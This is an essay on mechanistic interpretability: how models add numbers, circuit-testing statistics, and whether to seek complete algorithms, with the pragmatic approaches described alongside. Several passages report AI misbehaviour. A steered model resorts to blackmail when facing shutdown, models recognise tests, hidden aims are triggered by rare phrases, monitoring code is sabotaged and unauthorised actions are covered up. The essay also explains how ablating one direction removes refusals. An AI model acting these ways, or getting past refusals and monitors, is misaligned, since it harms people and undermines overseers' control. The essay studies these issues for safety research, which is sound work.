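*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway works on the last digits, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to features for totals ending in 5. Such lookup features behave like entries in an addition table. The other pathway estimates that the total is about 92. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of carrying the 1, but the graph shows no carrying step.

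In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three open models represent numbers on a helix. A number's position along the helix reflects its size, and its positions around four circles reflect its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For example, to add 36 and 59 on the circle for 10, their angles of 216 and 324 degrees are summed to 540. This is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, which is the last digit of the answer. On the circle for 100, their angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

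In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) concluded that Llama3-8B and other models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and promote the answers that fit it. For instance, one neuron promotes answers between 150 and 180. For 36 + 59, some neurons might promote totals in the nineties and others totals ending in 5, and the model would answer 95 because both groups promote it.

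| Account | How the model represents the numbers | How it reaches 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup features | Last digits and approximate sizes | An entry for 6 + 9 combined with a rough total |
| Trigonometry | Positions on a helix | Adding angles on several circles |
| Heuristics | Ranges, remainders and other patterns | Many neurons each promote a set of answers |

The three accounts overlap more than their names suggest. A feature for "the total ends in 5" and a neuron that promotes such totals could both depend on the same point on the circle for 10. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, October 2025) found a similar overlap in how a model counts the characters in a line. The model represented the count as a position on a curve, and separate features each covered a stretch of it, so the curve and the features described the same activations. None of the three accounts includes a separate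 carried digit, which may be why Mueller and colleagues could barely find one in Llama-3.1 8B.

The trigonometric and heuristic studies disagree about how the two numbers combine. Different models can't be the whole reason, because both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark established more about the representation than about this step, and they acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the neurons turn two helices into the helix for the total. A collection of heuristics could do this approximately, in which case "the model adds angles" would be a fair high-level summary even though the neurons followed no trigonometric formula. The same gap between summary and mechanism produced the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms in much smaller networks.

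The lookup account is based on graphs of single prompts in Claude, so it could be true of Claude but not of the other models. One model may also use several methods. Rai and colleagues compared five pairs of addition variants in Llama-3.1-8B. In three pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In the other two, only one of the circuits did.

### Narrower claims, stronger evidence

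Some of the best-supported results from 2026 describe only part of an algorithm. In preliminary work from May, Anthropic looked for the feature behind a dangerous behaviour in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to represent desperation, judging by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. Only one was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. In this one scenario, the connections correctly predicted which feature would cause the behaviour, which the usual labels could not do.

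He and colleagues used stricter statistics. They registered 224 claims about seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, such as "at most three heads are enough to carry the answer", and predicted how many interventions each test would need. They then tested 223 of the claims on newly drawn prompts, with a stopping rule that limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5 per cent, and confirmed 220. The usual practice of estimating a score from one batch of prompts is much less reliable. In their experiments on GPT-2 models, they accepted narrowly false claims 38 per cent of the time when they used batches of 100 prompts.

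They applied the same procedure to refusals. In five models, they confirmed with at most 200 interventions per model that removing a single direction reduces refusals to less than 10 per cent of harmful requests. Before the removal, the models refused between 65 and 91 per cent of 572 such requests, and afterwards at most 1.4 per cent. Adding a direction made them refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests. This is very strong evidence that refusal in these models depends on the direction, but it doesn't explain how a model decides that a request is harmful.

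## Deciding whether to seek a complete algorithm

In five language models, He and colleagues could switch off refusals without knowing how any of the models recognises a harmful request. They would have learned more from a complete algorithm, but finding one would have taken far more work, and there may not be one that a person could read. Whether to look for such an algorithm depends on how likely it is to exist and what the explanation is for.

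### The principle of explanatory optimism

The search for a complete algorithm assumes that when a network generalises, humans can understand the algorithms it has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the principle of explanatory optimism. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

They expect to find structure in a network because its training data comes from a world full of regularities. For example, a table of a pendulum's position at every moment would be very long, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce all of it. A network can handle new inputs only by picking up some of these regularities, so its computation should have a description much shorter than a list of its answers.

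This argument supports only half of the principle, because a short description may still be unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original but no easier to understand. They also note that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people. A related paper by Ayonrinde proposes teaching people these concepts, which could let them follow more algorithms. Doing so would also make the principle harder to refute, since any failure could mean that nobody had learned the right concept yet.

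The principle concerns the network's own steps, so a readable program doesn't satisfy it just by giving the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. The copy of the dog-and-cat network with weights of 1 and 0 falls short of this standard because all its scores are wrong, even though it gets every answer right.

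A network that memorises random answers is not a counterexample, because the principle applies only to networks that generalise. A failed attempt at interpretation is also weak evidence, because the researcher may have used the wrong method. Stronger evidence would be a method that reliably finds the algorithm in networks known to contain one but fails on trained networks that generalise well. Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison. Two networks compiled from programs passed all their strict tests, but the circuit proposed for choosing names in GPT-2 small failed them. That result counts against only that circuit, and a better one might pass.

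Arithmetic in language models may be a harder case. If Llama3-8B adds numbers by combining very many heuristics, and no shorter rule summarises them, a person could understand each heuristic but still be unable to follow the whole computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes use memorised answers or faulty heuristics, and claim only that some networks have learned genuine algorithms.

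The decision also depends on how much time the reader has. At one minute per neuron, reading labels for the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take almost 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

Some evidence is encouraging. In 2020, Olah said that nobody understood any non-trivial network. Cammarata now claims to understand most of one, the retrained InceptionV1, and found it broadly readable in versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. However, it is an image classifier, and understanding most of its neurons still falls short of writing down how it classifies every picture.

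### The case for a complete account

When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI announced their sparse models in November 2025, they said that mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse engineer models completely. They conceded that this approach had so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. But they argued that an explanation at the most detailed level requires fewer assumptions and so deserves more confidence.

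A probe for deception needs examples that someone has correctly labelled as deceptive. Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters, and OpenAI considered it brittle to rely entirely on this. That concern has grown. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good reason to look inside models, though a monitor that reads activations might be enough without a complete algorithm.

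The strongest argument for completeness is that a partial account may leave out the part that matters. Suppose a model behaves well except when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which happens once in 100,000 prompts. An explanation that omits the phrase could still predict the model's behaviour on 99.999 per cent of prompts. Even Greenblatt's demanding standard of 99 per cent of the loss might not expose the omission.

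People can discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, only by trying it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. No finite set of trials could establish that this had been done, because the claim would cover every possible prompt. Amodei also says that people avoid using AI for some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour.

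A complete algorithm is also easier to check, because it gives a prediction for every input. Gross and colleagues turned explanations of small transformers into guarantees that covered all 17 million inputs. They had difficulty with small unexplained errors, which suggests that such guarantees will be much harder to get for large models.

OpenAI's results are more modest than its aim. One circuit determines the type of a variable called "current" in Python code. When the code defines the variable as a set, an attention head copies the variable's name to the position of "set()". A later head uses the name to find that position and copies the type to where the variable next occurs. OpenAI couldn't explain this circuit completely, but found that simple partial explanations of such behaviours still predicted what the model would do. This is encouraging for interpretability, though it slightly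 weakens the argument that only complete explanations are good enough.

OpenAI calls the programme "a very ambitious bet" and says that large parts of even its sparse models remain unexplained. Because these models take so much compute, it suggests either extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or finding more efficient ways to train readable ones. It also hopes to collect patterns that recur in sparse circuits to guide investigations of the most capable models, which would be useful long before anyone had a complete account. The company's leadership still seems interested in the area. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

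### The pragmatic case

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers work directly on obstacles to advanced AI going well and measure their progress with experiments.

The main example in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the next day, is a problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in the model at all, but the model was also much better than its predecessors at recognising a test. Researchers recorded its activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and on another such as "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations:

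d = h_test − h_user

new h = h − d

This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so Anthropic could use its misalignment tests again. Nanda points out that a single pair of prompts was enough, and that years of work towards near-complete understanding contributed nothing to the solution.

Researchers can subtract d without knowing how the model recognises a test, but the method depends on d being labelled correctly. If d also contained a general tendency towards caution, subtracting d could cause bad behaviour unrelated to recognising the test. Researchers can check for this by subtracting other directions of the same length and by observing the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks.

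Nanda's second example is the team's work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations in an interpretable form, and Nanda doubts that it learned much. It then began testing them on practical tasks. They were useful for finding explanations that nobody had thought of, but simple probes and directions like d worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

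The team now starts from a long-term goal, such as making future models believe they are not being tested, and chooses a task on current models that should measure progress toward it. Nanda still allows for research driven by curiosity, but aims to stop after two weeks and look for an objective task that could show whether the findings are true and useful.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports this approach, warns that the more people optimise a substitute task, the less it tends to track the real goal. For instance, a team that counted how often a model mentions being in a test could reduce the count by training the model not to mention it, but the model might still recognise tests as well as before. In response, Nanda recommends choosing tasks that researchers have good reason to think track the goal, but this is hard to confirm when the goal concerns models that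 don't exist yet.

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader objects that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. This is a fair objection to requiring researchers to justify every project in advance, but it doesn't show that the search for complete algorithms is the project most likely to produce a breakthrough.

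The pragmatic case also relies on a forecast. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda saw no path to deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy AI systems at or above human level. Cammarata is more hopeful, partly because AI agents can now run experiments on neurons at a scale people can't. Khan and colleagues found agents weaker at working out how components fit together. If agents become much better at this, the forecast may prove too pessimistic.

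### Doubts about the aim itself

Someone could agree with Nanda about priorities and still think a complete algorithm would be worth having. A more fundamental objection is that the largest models may not have one that anybody could use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that researchers know every weight and can calculate every activation, but still don't understand the system. If a model's abilities come from very many small contributions, describing each one more accurately won't produce a readable algorithm.

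Brain research gives some support to this doubt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that different groups got different results when they studied the same question with the same brain-imaging data. Critics also complained that brain scans offered predictions without explaining how the brain works, and so had little value for patients. One brain region can take part in several functions, so activity there doesn't show which function is at work. Inferring a language model's aim from one active feature could be wrong for the same reason.

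But researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and change any activation they like, none of which is possible with a brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing explanations against serious alternatives and reporting how uncertain they are, rather than giving up because of the comparison with brains.

Another reply is that an algorithm can be complete at one level while leaving out detail below it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. An account of an algorithm doesn't need to list every multiplication, just as a weather forecaster can explain a storm without following every molecule.

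The disagreement is then about whether the omitted detail ever affects anything important. In the dog-and-cat network, the rule "the fur decides" leaves out the nose. This omission is harmless unless an unusual animal has a fur activation of 0.5. For a large model, nobody knows in advance which omissions are safe. This is probably the sceptic's best argument, because it applies even if explanatory optimism is largely true.

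### What Anthropic now favours

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and more tractable to translate its internal activity into text.

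The team currently prioritises detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, or which part of the situation influenced its decision.

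Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to translate activations into text. They start with two copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations h into a written description, and the other sees only that description and tries to recover the activations:

h → description → ĥ

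Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. On a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool outperformed agents without it.

However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "poodle" means grass, and the reconstruction would be just as accurate. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that such a tool, meant to monitor a model's thoughts, can describe thoughts the model didn't have. To guard against such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases monitors in production on tools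 of this kind, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Anthropic has also improved the Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. The original averages over many positions in a text with equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it more reliably found the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

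Both tools could reveal that a model represents "Texas" as an intermediate step in producing "Austin", but they would not supply the rule for getting from one to the other. They provide possible variables for an algorithm, which is enough for many investigations.

### Choosing an explanation for a purpose

In their survey, Barez and colleagues list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem in the field. They treat ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as two of six research orientations. The other four are studying how models learn, tracing the causes of their behaviour over time, asking models to interpret themselves, and automating the research. They also compare evidence from inside models with behavioural tests and consider how to combine the two.

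The experiments so far suggest the following matches between purposes and methods.

| Purpose | What is usually enough | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often a model fails on familiar inputs | A behavioural test on a representative sample | How it does on other inputs |
| Detect a known concept while the model is in use | A probe that works on new data | Whether the model uses the concept |
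| Remove a spurious cue | Labelled features, an ablation, and a test where the cue is misleading | How the other features combine |
| Find out why a model did something unexpected | Features or text descriptions that suggest causes, and interventions to test them | Whether the same cause operates elsewhere |
| Predict failures on new kinds of input | A written rule for that behaviour | Behaviours the rule doesn't cover |
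| Show that a model has no hidden aim | A nearly complete account, which nobody has for a large model | |

An engineer can remove a spurious cue with little understanding of the network, as Marks and colleagues showed in their work on biographies. After ablating a classifier's grass feature, the engineer can test the classifier on photographs of dogs indoors and cats on grass. If its answers don't improve, the classifier may also represent grass elsewhere, and the engineer needs to find out more about the circuit.

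Investigating a single incident takes more work. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be sabotaging the code, or it might be confused. An investigator could check whether it makes the same mistake in code unrelated to monitoring, then change the features that seem to represent oversight and see whether the flaw disappears. This requires a causal explanation of one decision, but not of the rest of the model.

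A written algorithm is most valuable for predicting failures on new kinds of input. Gao and colleagues' bracket rule, for instance, predicted mistakes on long lists. Testing on short lists would not have revealed these mistakes, and a probe for nested lists might have worked perfectly on the short examples without revealing them either. The algorithm only has to cover the behaviour in question, so the engineer can usually look for one that explains a single task instead of the whole model.

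Hidden aims are the hardest case, because methods that can find one can't show that there are none. A feature or a text description can lead an auditor to a hidden aim, and an intervention can confirm it. If the auditor finds nothing, there may still be an aim in the part of the model that nobody has explained. Behavioural tests can also miss hidden aims. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 random prompts. Even with that many, the tester will miss the behaviour if the phrase that triggers it never occurs in them. Barez and colleagues include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and an audit that finds nothing can easily create it.

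A monitor can check for signs of the hidden aim while the model is in use and stop the model when they appear, so nobody has to find the phrase in advance. That may be good enough if someone can intervene before any harm is done and the monitor has caught similar behaviour in models with deliberately planted aims. If a single missed case would be disastrous, a monitor with an unknown error rate isn't enough. The safer choice is to limit what the model can do, because current methods don't provide a complete algorithm that would justify trusting it.
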